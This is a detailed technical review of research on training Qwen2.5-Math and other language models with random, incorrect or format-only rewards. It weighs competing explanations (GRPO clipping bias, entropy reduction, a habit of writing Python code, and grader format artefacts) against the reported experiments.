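At γ = 0.001, with 64 questions in a batch, only about one group per batch has any effect. In that group, one rollout almost always has a reward of 1 and the other fifteen have 0, so the rewarded rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 and the rest get −0.26 each. Over 250 batches, roughly the length of these runs, only about 256 rollouts receive a reward, and any explanation of the random-reward effect has to account for how so few could produce it.

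Accuracy also stayed high after it rose. This needs explaining as much as the rise, because updates with no preferred direction should be about as likely to move a model away from a good state as towards one.

### Other model families

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. Two were general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Four were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The last two were OLMo 2 7B and the same model after supervised fine-tuning.

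Both general Qwen2.5 models clearly improved under every reward except the random one, including the incorrect reward. The large gains from random rewards occurred in Qwen2.5-Math, the version with extra mathematical training, so the claim that random rewards improve "Qwen" is too broad.

Outside the Qwen family, even the non-random spurious rewards mostly failed to improve accuracy. The OLMo models improved substantially only with ground truth rewards. Otherwise they stayed fairly flat, except that the fine-tuned OLMo got worse under the format and incorrect rewards. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct benefited from ground truth and majority vote, the two rewards that carry information about correctness. For each weak or spurious reward, at least one model gained far less than Qwen did, and often its accuracy stayed flat or fell.

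Shao and colleagues conjecture that models in the same family behave alike because they share pretraining data. They also found that smaller models benefited less often from spurious rewards, and suggest that larger models retain more from pretraining that these rewards can bring out. They tested only one or two sizes per family, so the evidence about size is thin.

The prompts also differed between model families. Qwen2.5-Math received its official system prompt, which asks for a boxed answer, while the other models received only the question. This probably lowered some starting scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B began at 3.0% on MATH-500, which is implausibly low as a measure of its mathematical ability, given that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began at 36.2%. A model that starts this low because it doesn't box its answers can gain a lot just by learning to do so, so the gains of the general Qwen2.5 models are less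 surprising than those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But OLMo 2 7B also began low, at 9.0%, and improved little with the format reward.

A single run is also weak evidence that a model cannot gain from spurious rewards. Mao and colleagues ran random-reward training eight times from each of several checkpoints in one model's pretraining. Accuracy fell in all eight runs from one checkpoint, while from another it rose in six and fell in two. The repeated runs in *Spurious Rewards* used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so its flat or falling curves for Llama and OLMo could partly be due to chance. According to *Checking the Checkers*, later research found gains from spurious rewards outside the Qwen family.

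Shao and colleagues also tested the rewards on three models that had already been through reinforcement learning: two Qwen2.5 Instruct models and Tulu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B. Almost none of the rewards improved these models. The Qwen models barely improved even with ground-truth rewards, probably because their earlier training had already produced the gains this procedure could offer.

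### AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

The format, incorrect and random rewards raised scores more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with the ground-truth reward, 10.3 with the format reward, and 10.2 with either the incorrect or the random reward. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, the ground-truth reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards, including majority vote, changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

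The contrast rests on very few problems, since 10.2 points is about three problems and 4.5 points is between one and two. It is still the best evidence in the paper that training with correct rewards has an effect that training with spurious rewards does not. On MATH-500 alone, rewarding answers that match a majority vote, or even wrong labels, appears to work almost as well as rewarding correct answers.

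Shao and colleagues speculate that the 2025 questions differ more from what Qwen learned in pretraining, so bringing out that knowledge no longer helps. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised older benchmark problems. The results fit both explanations, but the 2025 exam may also have been harder for this model.

On AIME, the other families showed broadly the same pattern, with more noise. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained only from the ground-truth and majority-vote rewards, whereas Qwen2.5-7B gained from incorrect labels and Qwen2.5-1.5B from the format reward.

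### Two published methods on other models

The dependence on Qwen matters for more than random rewards, because many papers had proposed cheap substitutes for an answer key and tested them mainly on Qwen. Shao and colleagues tried two of these methods on all ten of their models.

One was test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the test questions without seeing the answers. The original paper, *TTRL* (2025), samples 64 responses per question, uses the most common answer as the label, and trains on 32 of the responses. Five of the models in its main list are Qwen models. Its gains are not directly comparable with those from majority-vote labels in *Spurious Rewards*, because *TTRL* trains on the test questions and its labels change as the model changes, while the labels in *Spurious Rewards* are fixed.

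The other was one-shot reinforcement learning, which uses a correct answer key but only one training question. With it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 26.0 points on MATH-500, close to the 29.1 it gained with the full question set. Yiping Wang, the lead author of the one-shot paper, also co-wrote *Spurious Rewards*, so the re-test was partly Wang's own work.

Both methods matched ground-truth training on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, brought no gains on other models. The conclusion that a result on Qwen needs checking on other models seems methodologically right to me, but the re-test was not entirely fair to the two methods. Shao and colleagues kept the original TTRL settings for every model because they lacked the computing power to search for better ones. They also used the same question for every model in the one-shot runs, although the original paper says that different models may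 need different questions.

They also left out the original one-shot method's entropy term, which encourages varied output. This may have lowered their scores considerably. Their Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while the original team's published version of the model scores 71.2% in the same evaluation. If these choices could lower a Qwen model's score by 16 points, poor tuning may also explain some of the failures on Llama and OLMo.

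### What changed between versions

The figures moved before the paper settled. In May 2025, Nathan Lambert, a co-author, gave an early set in his newsletter, in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. They compare with the June figures as follows:

| Reward | May 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | +24.6 | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | +23.2 | +27.1 |
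| Incorrect | +21.2 | +24.1 |
| Random | +15.8 | +21.4 |
| Format | +19.8 | +13.8 |

The random and format rewards ranked in the opposite order in June from May. Longer training could explain the reversal, since the June runs had the May order at step 150 and the opposite order at the end. It can't explain every difference, because the score with the ground-truth reward barely changed over the second half of the June run yet is 4.5 points higher than in May. The broad finding held after the changes, but the exact ranking of the spurious rewards isn't reliable enough to support an argument.

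The February 2026 revision, which became the ICML 2026 paper, keeps the headline figures of 21.4 and 29.1 but changes the explanation. The June abstract left the exact mechanism to future work, while the 2026 abstract by Shao and colleagues attributes the effect to a bias that clipping introduces into GRPO. The June paper had already derived this bias and tested it by switching clipping off, but it offered this explanation only as a conjecture in the body text.

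In the 2026 abstract, Shao and colleagues also state more plainly that Qwen can make large gains without any real improvement in capability. They keep the June version's phrase about eliciting strong mathematical reasoning. In their summary for ICML, they recommend that researchers include spurious rewards as a control whenever they test a new training method.

### What the experiment leaves open

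As Lambert points out in Interconnects, the random reward is the only one in the experiment whose advantages are unrelated to what the model wrote. The updates should cancel out on average, and the gains alone don't show why the updates push the model in a consistent direction.

Clipping could provide that direction, but it can block an update only after an earlier update has moved the model, and at γ = 0.001 it has far fewer chances to do so. Chen and colleagues describe clipped training under random rewards as mainly changing the model's entropy. Even if they are right, more confident output is not necessarily more accurate. Something in Qwen2.5-Math must have made the favoured responses better than the rest, and the Llama and OLMo models apparently had less of it. One candidate is the habit of working through problems in Python code, which became more common during training. The scores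 can't show whether that habit, memorised answers or something else caused the improvement.

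## How a reward without information can change a model

GRPO scores each rollout against its group, so when a coin toss decides the rewards and most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are correct too. Shao and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves because it already answers many of its training questions correctly and random rewards mostly reinforce those correct answers.

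Suppose 12 of the 16 rollouts for a question are correct, and a fair coin flip decides whether each rollout gets a reward of 1 or 0. On average, six correct rollouts and two wrong ones get a 1, and the rest get a 0. With that split, the advantage is +1 for a reward of 1 and −1 for a reward of 0, so training pushes up the probability of six correct rollouts and two wrong ones, and pushes down the probability of the other six correct and two wrong.

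The same is true of a biased coin. Each of the 16 rollouts in a group has the same chance of being rewarded, so they all have the same expected advantage. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so that expected advantage must be zero.

The push on a token is its advantage times ∇ρ, the change in the model's parameters that raises the token's ratio fastest. Because the coin toss is independent of the text, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

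E[A · ∇ρ] = E[A] · E[∇ρ] = 0

Without clipping, the average update is therefore zero for every parameter in the model.

### Why the model moves anyway

The coin tosses in a single training run almost never produce pushes that cancel exactly. Over 300 training steps with eight updates each, the model receives 2,400 updates. A walker who takes 2,400 equal steps, each forward or back at random, typically ends up about 49 steps (√2,400) from the start. A model can drift in the same way, but different random seeds should take it in different directions, so drift alone is unlikely to explain the consistent gains that Shao and colleagues found across seeds.

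Updates with no preferred direction can still raise accuracy on average, because accuracy is a curved function of the parameters. Suppose a model chooses between a method that always gives the right answer and one that never does. It picks the good method 20% of the time, and the choice depends on a single internal score. Raising the score by 1 increases the good method's share to 40%, and lowering it by 1 reduces the share to 8%. An update that is equally likely to do either therefore raises expected accuracy to 24%, a gain of four points. If the model started at 80%, the same update would lower expected accuracy by four points, and at 50% it would leave it unchanged.

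For a small step δ in one parameter θ, the rule is

average of acc(θ + δ) ≈ acc(θ) + ½ · acc″(θ) · average of δ²

where acc″ measures how sharply the accuracy curve bends, and in which direction. The effect grows with the square of the step, so doubling the learning rate makes it four times as large.

Curvature alone probably doesn't explain a 21-point gain. In the example, it favours the rarer method, whereas random rewards strengthened a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. But a real model has billions of parameters, and its accuracy could curve upward or downward along any of them.

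The random steps also shrink when a model becomes consistent. If all 16 rollouts were identical, the pushes up and down would fall on the same tokens and cancel exactly. This may partly explain why accuracy stayed high once it had risen, whatever caused the rise.

### How clipping could give noise a direction

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping removes some of the pushes in an unbalanced way. Their derivation has four steps:

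1. The sign of a rollout's advantage depends only on the coin, so it has no connection with the tokens in the rollout.
2. By the time GRPO reaches a given rollout, earlier updates on the same batch may have changed the probabilities of its tokens.
3. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping blocks pushes up but not pushes down. After a fall of more than 20%, it does the reverse.
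4. Pushes up and down therefore cancel only for tokens that are still within the limits.

| Token's ratio ρ when its rollout's turn comes | Average push |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | +μ · ∇ρ, which raises its probability |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | 0 |
| Above 1.2 | −μ · ∇ρ, which lowers its probability |

Here μ is the chance of a positive advantage times its average size when it is positive. With a fair coin and 16 rollouts, μ is about 0.48.

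The bias pulls tokens back towards the probabilities they had at sampling. It also favours likely tokens over unlikely ones, because the limits are proportional to a token's probability. Shao and colleagues compare a token that had a probability of 0.85 with one at 0.02. The table adds a token at 0.5 and shows how far each token's internal score would have to move to reach a limit if all other tokens' scores stayed the same.

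| Probability at sampling | Lower limit | Upper limit | Fall in score to reach lower limit | Rise in score to reach upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.98 | Impossible |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the token at 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02. Clipping therefore never blocks a push up on this token and can only bias it upward. The same is true of any token above 0.833. The token at 0.02 reaches its upper limit after gaining only 0.4 percentage points, after which further pushes up have no effect but pushes down still work.

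Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping gives likely tokens a net push up. But that push must be rare, because a token with probability 0.85 would first have to fall to 0.68 within a single batch. Clipping probably affects unlikely tokens more often. They reach the upper limit after a slightly smaller change in score than the lower one, so clipping should push them down more often than up, and the probability they lose goes to more likely alternatives.

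The idea comes from research with correct rewards. The developers of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, noticed that a model's responses to the same question became nearly identical during training. In a passage that Interconnects quotes, they attribute this to the upper limit, which makes it much easier to raise the probability of a likely token than an unlikely one. They therefore raised the limit.

To check the argument about random rewards, Shao and colleagues tracked the average probability that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to the tokens in its own rollouts. This probability rose during training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without clipping, which supports the claim that clipping concentrates a model on what it already tends to write. Shao and colleagues think this concentration makes Qwen2.5-Math more accurate because its usual way of answering is better than the alternatives.

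### Training without clipping

If clipping causes the gains, they should disappear without it. Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways:

- They deleted the clip from the code and kept making eight updates per batch.
- They used all 1,024 rollouts of a batch in a single update, so that every ratio was exactly 1.
- They reduced the batch to 128 rollouts, again with a single update.

Random rewards with clipping raised accuracy on MATH-500 by about 21 points, but none of the three alternatives produced a robust improvement in 650 training steps.

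Repeating the runs with other seeds gave less clear results. The runs with one update per batch stayed within a narrow range of accuracy. The runs with the clip removed varied greatly, and some reached high accuracy. Only the clipped runs improved consistently.

The flat runs are weak evidence for the clipping argument. As Shao and colleagues acknowledge, these runs made one update per step, while the clipped run made eight. In 650 steps they therefore made 650 updates, about as many as the clipped run made in its first 81 steps, and random rewards were slow to take effect even with clipping. Combining all 1,024 rollouts in one update also averages out more of the noise that could have moved the model.

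Deleting the clip from the code is a fairer test because the number of updates stays the same, but it also makes training less stable. If a token's probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.06, its ratio is 3, and the next push on it is three times as strong as it would be at a ratio of 1. Clipping would have blocked that push if it was upward. Such oversized pushes may explain the wide variation between these runs. A few lucky runs do not show that unclipped training helps on average, but they do show that a model can improve a great deal under random rewards without clipping.

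The runs in which only one rollout in a thousand earned a reward are harder to explain by clipping, because most batches contain at most one group that produces any update:

| Groups in a batch of 64 with unequal rewards | Share of batches |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| One | 37% |
| Two or more | 27% |

If the trainer processes each group's rollouts together, clipping can have an effect only in the last row, and even there it usually affects just two or three groups. Yet accuracy rose by roughly as much as it did with a fair coin. Either clipping on so few groups is enough to steer the model, or something else caused much of the gain in these runs.

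### How much clipping does

Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that clipping is too weak to be the cause. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same questions with rewards decided by a fair coin flip, matched the original experiment's learning rate and group size, and ran six seeds per setting. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens and about 0.1% on average, which is roughly four tokens in a rollout of 4,096. They put the figure below 1% for GRPO training generally.

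They also derive a bound. Let N be the sum of ratio times advantage over all the tokens in a rollout, with no clipping, and let C be the amount that clipping at the upper limit removes from that sum. With the settings of these experiments,

E|N| / E|C| ≥ 17.15

so the unclipped part of the objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

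The bound doesn't establish this, because it compares sizes and ignores signs. The unclipped pushes are large, but they point up and down at random, so over n updates they add up to only about √n times the size of one push. A steady bias adds up to n times its own size. If the bias is 17.15 times smaller but always points the same way, it catches up when

n = 17.15 · √n, so n = 17.15² ≈ 294

Neither paper includes this calculation, which assumes that the bias always points one way. That assumption favors the clipping argument, because clipping raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others. Still, 294 updates take only about 37 of the 300 training steps.

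The true number could be much higher, because 17.15 is only a lower limit on the ratio. If the ratio were above 49, even a perfectly steady bias would not catch up with the noise within 2,400 updates. But the bound is for a single rollout, and averaging many rollouts in each update cancels some of the noise. The theory also treats the successive updates on a batch as one step, although the argument of Shao and colleagues depends on what happens between them. Comparing the sizes therefore doesn't settle the question.

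The training runs are better evidence against clipping as the cause. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. They also tried stricter clip ratios of 0.15 and 0.1, which should strengthen any bias from clipping. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones all ended at about 70% on MATH-500, close to the 70.8% that Shao and colleagues reached with a ratio of 0.2. The ratio made no obvious difference to the final accuracy, though stricter clipping tended to make the successful runs more alike.

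Six seeds are not many when runs vary this much. If each run were equally likely to improve or decline, at least four of the six would improve about a third of the time. Some runs succeeded without clipping and others failed with it, which is good evidence that clipping is neither necessary nor sufficient. It remains unclear whether clipping makes success more likely. In September 2026, Mao and colleagues described the clipping account as still a conjecture.

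### Clipping and entropy

Chen and colleagues think clipping changes the model mainly by making it more confident. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, policy entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

A widely used first-order formula predicts no change in entropy in either case, because the predicted change depends on the correlation between a response's probability and its advantage, which is zero under random rewards. Chen and colleagues therefore include the second-order term, which depends on curvature, as in the earlier example about accuracy.

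For a policy with only two options, which have probabilities β and 1 − β, the expected change in entropy from one unclipped update is approximately

−c · η² · Φ, where Φ = 1 + (1 − 2β) · log(β / (1 − β))

Here η is the step size and c is a positive number that depends on the group size. Φ is positive when β lies between 0.176 and 0.824, so entropy falls on average. Outside that range Φ is negative and entropy rises.

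If a policy chooses between two equally likely options, its entropy is 0.69. Moving one option's internal score by 1 in either direction makes the split about 73 to 27 and lowers the entropy to 0.58. Any move away from an even split lowers the entropy, because an even split has the highest possible entropy. If one option instead has a probability of 0.95, the entropy is 0.20. Raising or lowering that option's score by 1 changes its probability to 0.98 or 0.87, and the entropy to 0.09 or 0.38. The average of these two entropies is 0.24, which is higher than at the start because a very confident policy has more entropy to gain than to lose.

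Chen and colleagues then estimated Φ for the real model by sampling 64 responses to each of 500 training questions. Φ was negative for 358 questions, which is consistent with the rise in entropy in the unclipped runs. Entropy fell in the clipped runs. For clipped training, they derived an upper limit on the change in entropy, with an extra term that depends on how often and how far tokens overshoot.

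This fits well with the rising token probabilities that Shao and colleagues measured. Both teams have evidence that clipping concentrates the model's output, but they disagree about whether that concentration causes the gain in accuracy.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that lower entropy does not guarantee higher accuracy. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder questions from past AIME exams, clipping still lowered entropy, but accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data and improved little. Without clipping, some runs on the same questions improved and others got worse, and in one of the improving runs accuracy and entropy rose together. Other researchers have reported gains from training models directly to lower their entropy, but Chen and colleagues expect random rewards to help mainly models that are strong on the training questions.

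The clearest success without clipping in these experiments came from another model family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1. Under random rewards without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, the updates became very large and accuracy collapsed. With clipping, the same model improved without collapsing. In this case, the initial gain did not depend on clipping, but clipping kept the training stable, as it was designed to do.

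### Algorithms without clipping

In *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025), Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test the training algorithms. All policies get the same average reward when rewards are random, so an algorithm that follows the true gradient should leave accuracy flat when averaged over many seeds. If accuracy consistently rises or falls, the cause must be the algorithm's departures from that gradient or the curvature described above.

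They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with four algorithms:

| Algorithm | How it uses rewards | Clipping | Result with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others | No | Flat |
| REBEL | Fits the change in two responses' relative probability to the difference in their rewards | No | Flat |
| PPO | Compares each reward with a learned estimate | Yes | Considerable change |
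| GRPO | Compares each reward with the group's average and divides by the standard deviation | Yes | Rose with one seed, fell with another |

RLOO and REBEL did improve the model when the rewards were correct, so they were not simply failing to train it.

RLOO is very close to GRPO without the clip. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, RLOO gives advantages of +0.67, −0.67, −0.67 and +0.67, while GRPO gives +1, −1, −1 and +1. Oertell and colleagues suspect that heuristics such as clipping and normalisation explain the effect of random rewards. Clipping is the more likely cause, because dividing by the standard deviation leaves the expected advantage at zero, so normalisation alone cannot make random rewards push the model in a consistent direction.

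The second experiment by Shao and colleagues involves no language model. An algorithm chooses repeatedly between two options with the same average reward, and starts out more likely to choose one of them. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method without clipping, favoured neither option. GRPO drifted towards the one that was likelier at the start. Nothing in this problem corresponds to pretraining, memorised answers or a badly chosen prompt, so the bias must come from the algorithm. This is the cleanest support for the first part of their argument, that GRPO can turn noise into a preference for what is already likely.

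The language-model runs by Oertell and colleagues give less support to the second part, that this preference makes Qwen2.5-Math-7B more accurate. Accuracy fell with one of the seeds, which suggests that the effect is unreliable, at least with their settings.

According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues attribute the gains to both evaluation artefacts and algorithmic heuristics. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples or asked to reason step by step, since neither requires training. This is a fair objection to the size of the 21-point gain, because the starting score depended so much on the prompt. It doesn't explain why an algorithm with clipping changed the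 model and one without it did not, when both were evaluated on the same test.

### Why the experiments disagree

All three teams worked with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and random rewards, but their experiments differed in several other ways:

| | Shao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR | MATH |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
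| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| GRPO with clipping | Consistent gains | Some runs gained, others did not | One seed up, another down |
| Training without clipping | No robust gain, occasional large ones | Often improved | Flat with RLOO and REBEL |

The settings of Oertell and colleagues come from a comparison by Chen and colleagues. A learning rate five times lower makes each random step about five times smaller and any effect of curvature about 25 times smaller. It also makes tokens less likely to reach the clipping limits. This could explain why accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL but changed a lot in the unclipped runs of Chen and colleagues. It cannot be the whole explanation, because PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably in the same study as RLOO and REBEL.

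Oertell and colleagues also limited rollouts to 1,024 tokens, a quarter of what Qwen2.5-Math-7B can handle. A limit that low can cut off a long solution before the final answer, so a run could raise accuracy just because it happened to shorten the model's solutions, or lower it by lengthening them, even if the mathematics was equally good.

The prompt is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement between the other two teams. According to Chen and colleagues, the original experiment left out the usual instruction to box the final answer, while their own included it. But the official Qwen prompt that Shao and colleagues used contains that instruction.

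A possible difference in batch size may matter more. Shao and colleagues use 128 as the number of rollouts in one update. Chen and colleagues list a batch size of 128 and a group size of 16, which could mean 128 questions and therefore 2,048 rollouts. Chen and colleagues also used different training software, verl, which may divide a batch into updates differently. With fewer updates per batch, token probabilities would drift less before the model trains on those tokens, so clipping would affect fewer of them and any bias from it would be weaker. The low clipping rate that Chen and colleagues measured may therefore not apply to the original runs.

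## Habits from pretraining that the training strengthens

Clipping can only push a model towards responses it already tends to give, so it raises accuracy only if those responses are better than the alternatives. Shao and colleagues think Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a common and useful habit, which they call code reasoning, of answering a mathematics question by writing a Python program and then predicting its output. If they are right, spurious rewards only make the model use its better method more often, without teaching it any new mathematics. They present this as a case study and expect other habits to matter too.

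### Programs that nobody runs

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B is asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It states the distance formula, then writes a short program to compute the distance. The model has no interpreter, so it also generates the program's output itself, token by token. The result, 10.816653826391969, matches √117 to 14 decimal places. The model then gives its answer as 3√13, which equals √117 and is in the required form.

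Such precision is unusual. Lambert reports in Interconnects that on a question from the MATH test set, OpenAI's o3 got about eight decimal places right without running code, while OLMo 32B went wrong at the fourth.

Shao and colleagues conjecture that Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw many worked solutions with code during pretraining. The model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in well-known benchmark questions, but it stopped writing code when they retold the same questions with a different story. Its habit of writing code therefore seems to depend on how a question is worded, which is odd for a general method of calculation.

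### Code and accuracy before and during training

Before any reinforcement learning, the models differed greatly in how often they wrote code on MATH-500 and how well they did when they used it. "Prose" here means an answer in ordinary language and formulas, without code.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
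| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The June 2025 version of the paper gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on answers without code as 28.0% in its introduction and 35.0% in its table. The lower figure must be right. The model used code in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were correct. If 28.0% of the remaining answers were correct, its overall accuracy would be 49.4%, which matches its known score before training. A figure of 35.0% would make it 51.8%. The figures for the other three models are consistent with their overall scores. The wrong figure may be a copying error, because 35.0% is also the share of answers without code.

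The general Qwen2.5-7B and the fine-tuned OLMo wrote code even more often than the mathematics models, but their results were worse when they did. The fine-tuned OLMo's figure for prose is very uncertain because it rests on only ten answers. The Llama Instruct models, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote code.

Shao and colleagues tracked code use during training by measuring the share of responses that contained the word "python". For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this share rose to around 90% within 15 steps under every reward except the coin toss, where it rose more slowly but reached 95.6%. With correct rewards, the share later fell to 47% by step 150, below where it started, although accuracy had reached 78.2%. Shao and colleagues take this decline as a sign that correct rewards improve the model's ability to solve problems in prose.

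In the general Qwen2.5-7B, correct rewards reduced code use, and about 94% of the model's average gain came from questions where it switched from code to prose. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that correct rewards also made the same model write less code on logic puzzles, while format and random rewards did not significantly change how often it did.

Correct rewards favour whichever method succeeds. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) finds that the methods with the highest success rates are more common in a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on correct rewards than in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Random rewards can at best strengthen whichever method is already common, which in Qwen2.5-Math-7B also happened to be the more accurate one.

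### Where the extra correct answers came from

Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test questions by the method Qwen2.5-Math-7B used before training and at step 150. Averaged over the five rewards, questions that switched from prose to code supplied 58.3% of the gain. The average hides large differences between rewards, which become visible when their percentages are converted back into numbers of questions:

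| Reward | Extra questions solved | Prose to code | Prose both times | Code both times | Code to prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 144 | 36 | 62 | 14 | 32 |
| Majority vote | 135 | 68 | 29 | 24 | 14 |
| Incorrect | 121 | 71 | 18 | 28 | 4 |
| Format | 110 | 83 | 8 | 21 | −2 |
| Random | 78 | 64 | 16 | −9 | 7 |

With random rewards, 64 of the 78 extra correct answers came from questions where the model switched to code. It got slightly worse on questions it had answered in code both before and after training. With correct rewards, the largest share of the extra correct answers came from questions it answered in prose both times.

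The use of code can't easily explain why accuracy also rose on questions the model answered in prose both before and after training. In the random-reward run there were 33 such questions, and accuracy on them rose from 45% to 94%. With correct rewards there were 103, and accuracy rose from 28% to 88%. Such a steep rise in 150 steps seems to come more from removing some obstacle that had kept the model from getting credit for problems it could already solve than from better mathematics.

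Unreadable answers could be that obstacle. The grader found no final answer in about 105 of the untrained model's 500 responses. If all of those were in prose, only 70 prose responses had a readable answer, and 49 of them (70%) were correct, compared with 60.9% of code responses. The real split was probably less lopsided, but the gap between code and prose could still come largely from code responses more often ending with an answer the grader could read, even if writing code doesn't improve the reasoning.

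### Forcing and forbidding code

Interventions are better evidence because the experimenters decide which method the model uses. In the first, Shao and colleagues did no further training and forced each model to begin its response with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Change in points | Accuracy with the forced sentence | Usual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 60.4% | 36.2% |
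| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 13.0% | 3.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.2 | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | −2.8 | 18.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 22.2% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −21.6 | 15.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | −28.6 | 8.2% | 36.8% |

Most of these results fit the claim. The two mathematics models improved a lot, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended up close to the 60.9% it had achieved before when it wrote code unprompted. Qwen2.5-7B got much worse, as its poor record with code would suggest. The exception is Qwen2.5-1.5B, which improved despite having no habit of writing code. Its starting score was so low that almost any change in how it answered might have helped.

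The second intervention gave a reward of 1 to any response containing the word "python". Writing that word alone was enough to get the reward, but after 20 training steps more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers used code. The Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much accuracy as they had from the forced sentence, while the other models improved little. So a reward that ignores correctness can raise accuracy if it strengthens a habit that helps the model solve problems.

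The third intervention discouraged code use by rewarding a response only if it met the original condition and also avoided the word "python". If spurious rewards work by increasing code use, this should remove the gains.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved with the format reward when code was forbidden. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems that the gains come from using code more often, because forbidding code also takes away the model's better method. If the model did stop writing code, its accuracy in prose must have risen from 28% to about 49% to keep the overall score steady.

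With the incorrect reward, however, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as much on MATH-500 without code as with it, though the ban reduced its gains on AMC and AIME. Correct rewards also improved the model without code. Writing code more often is therefore enough to raise the model's score but isn't necessary, and Shao and colleagues suggest that the incorrect reward also strengthens other habits.

Forbidding code often helped the models that use it badly. The fine-tuned OLMo got worse under the plain format and incorrect rewards, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively when those rewards also excluded responses containing code. This supports the broader claim about habits, since the gains came from discouraging a bad habit in a model outside the Qwen family.

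These runs lasted only about 60 steps and didn't include the coin-toss reward. The habit explanation matters most for that reward, because a coin toss has no other obvious way to help. Combining it with a ban on code would favour prose, so the reward would no longer be random, but the result would still show whether the model could improve without its usual method.

Writing code also cannot explain every gain outside mathematics. In *Mirage or Method?*, spurious rewards improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two kinds of logic task, even though the model almost never wrote code for them before or after training.

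### Finishing the answer

Qwen2.5-Math models repeat themselves more than Llama and OLMo models do, and Shao and colleagues noticed that answers with code often avoid this repetition. They therefore tried a reward of 0 for any response that repeats some string more than ten times, and 1 for every other response. Training with this reward improved both sizes of Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 and AMC, but it had little effect on the other models or made them worse.

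A response that repeats itself may reach the length limit before it gives an answer, and the grader then marks it wrong even if the first half was good. A reward that discourages repetition can therefore raise the score without improving the reasoning. This would also explain why prose answers improved so steeply without any change of method.

An even simpler habit is putting the answer in the format the grader reads. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much this affects scores, using released models that other groups had trained with correct rewards on mathematics. In one example, the base model ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model puts a B in a box. Both answers are right, but a grader that reads only boxes credits only the trained model. On 500 multiple-choice science questions, training raised the score by 30.6 points under a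 box-only grader, but by only 9.8 points under a grader that accepted either form.

Across three multiple-choice benchmarks and four pairs of models, 82% of the reported gain disappeared in this way. Lyu also had language models read a sample of the responses in place of the second grader, and the share was 77%. But in a pair of models with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, almost none of the gain was due to format.

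On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the effect was close to zero. Among responses with a clear answer, 96% to 97% contained a box both before and after training. The unreadable responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B therefore probably lacked a clear final answer more often than they lacked only a box. If so, the format reward helped largely by getting the model to finish its solutions. Lyu's figures combine several models and prompts, so they don't establish this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B specifically.

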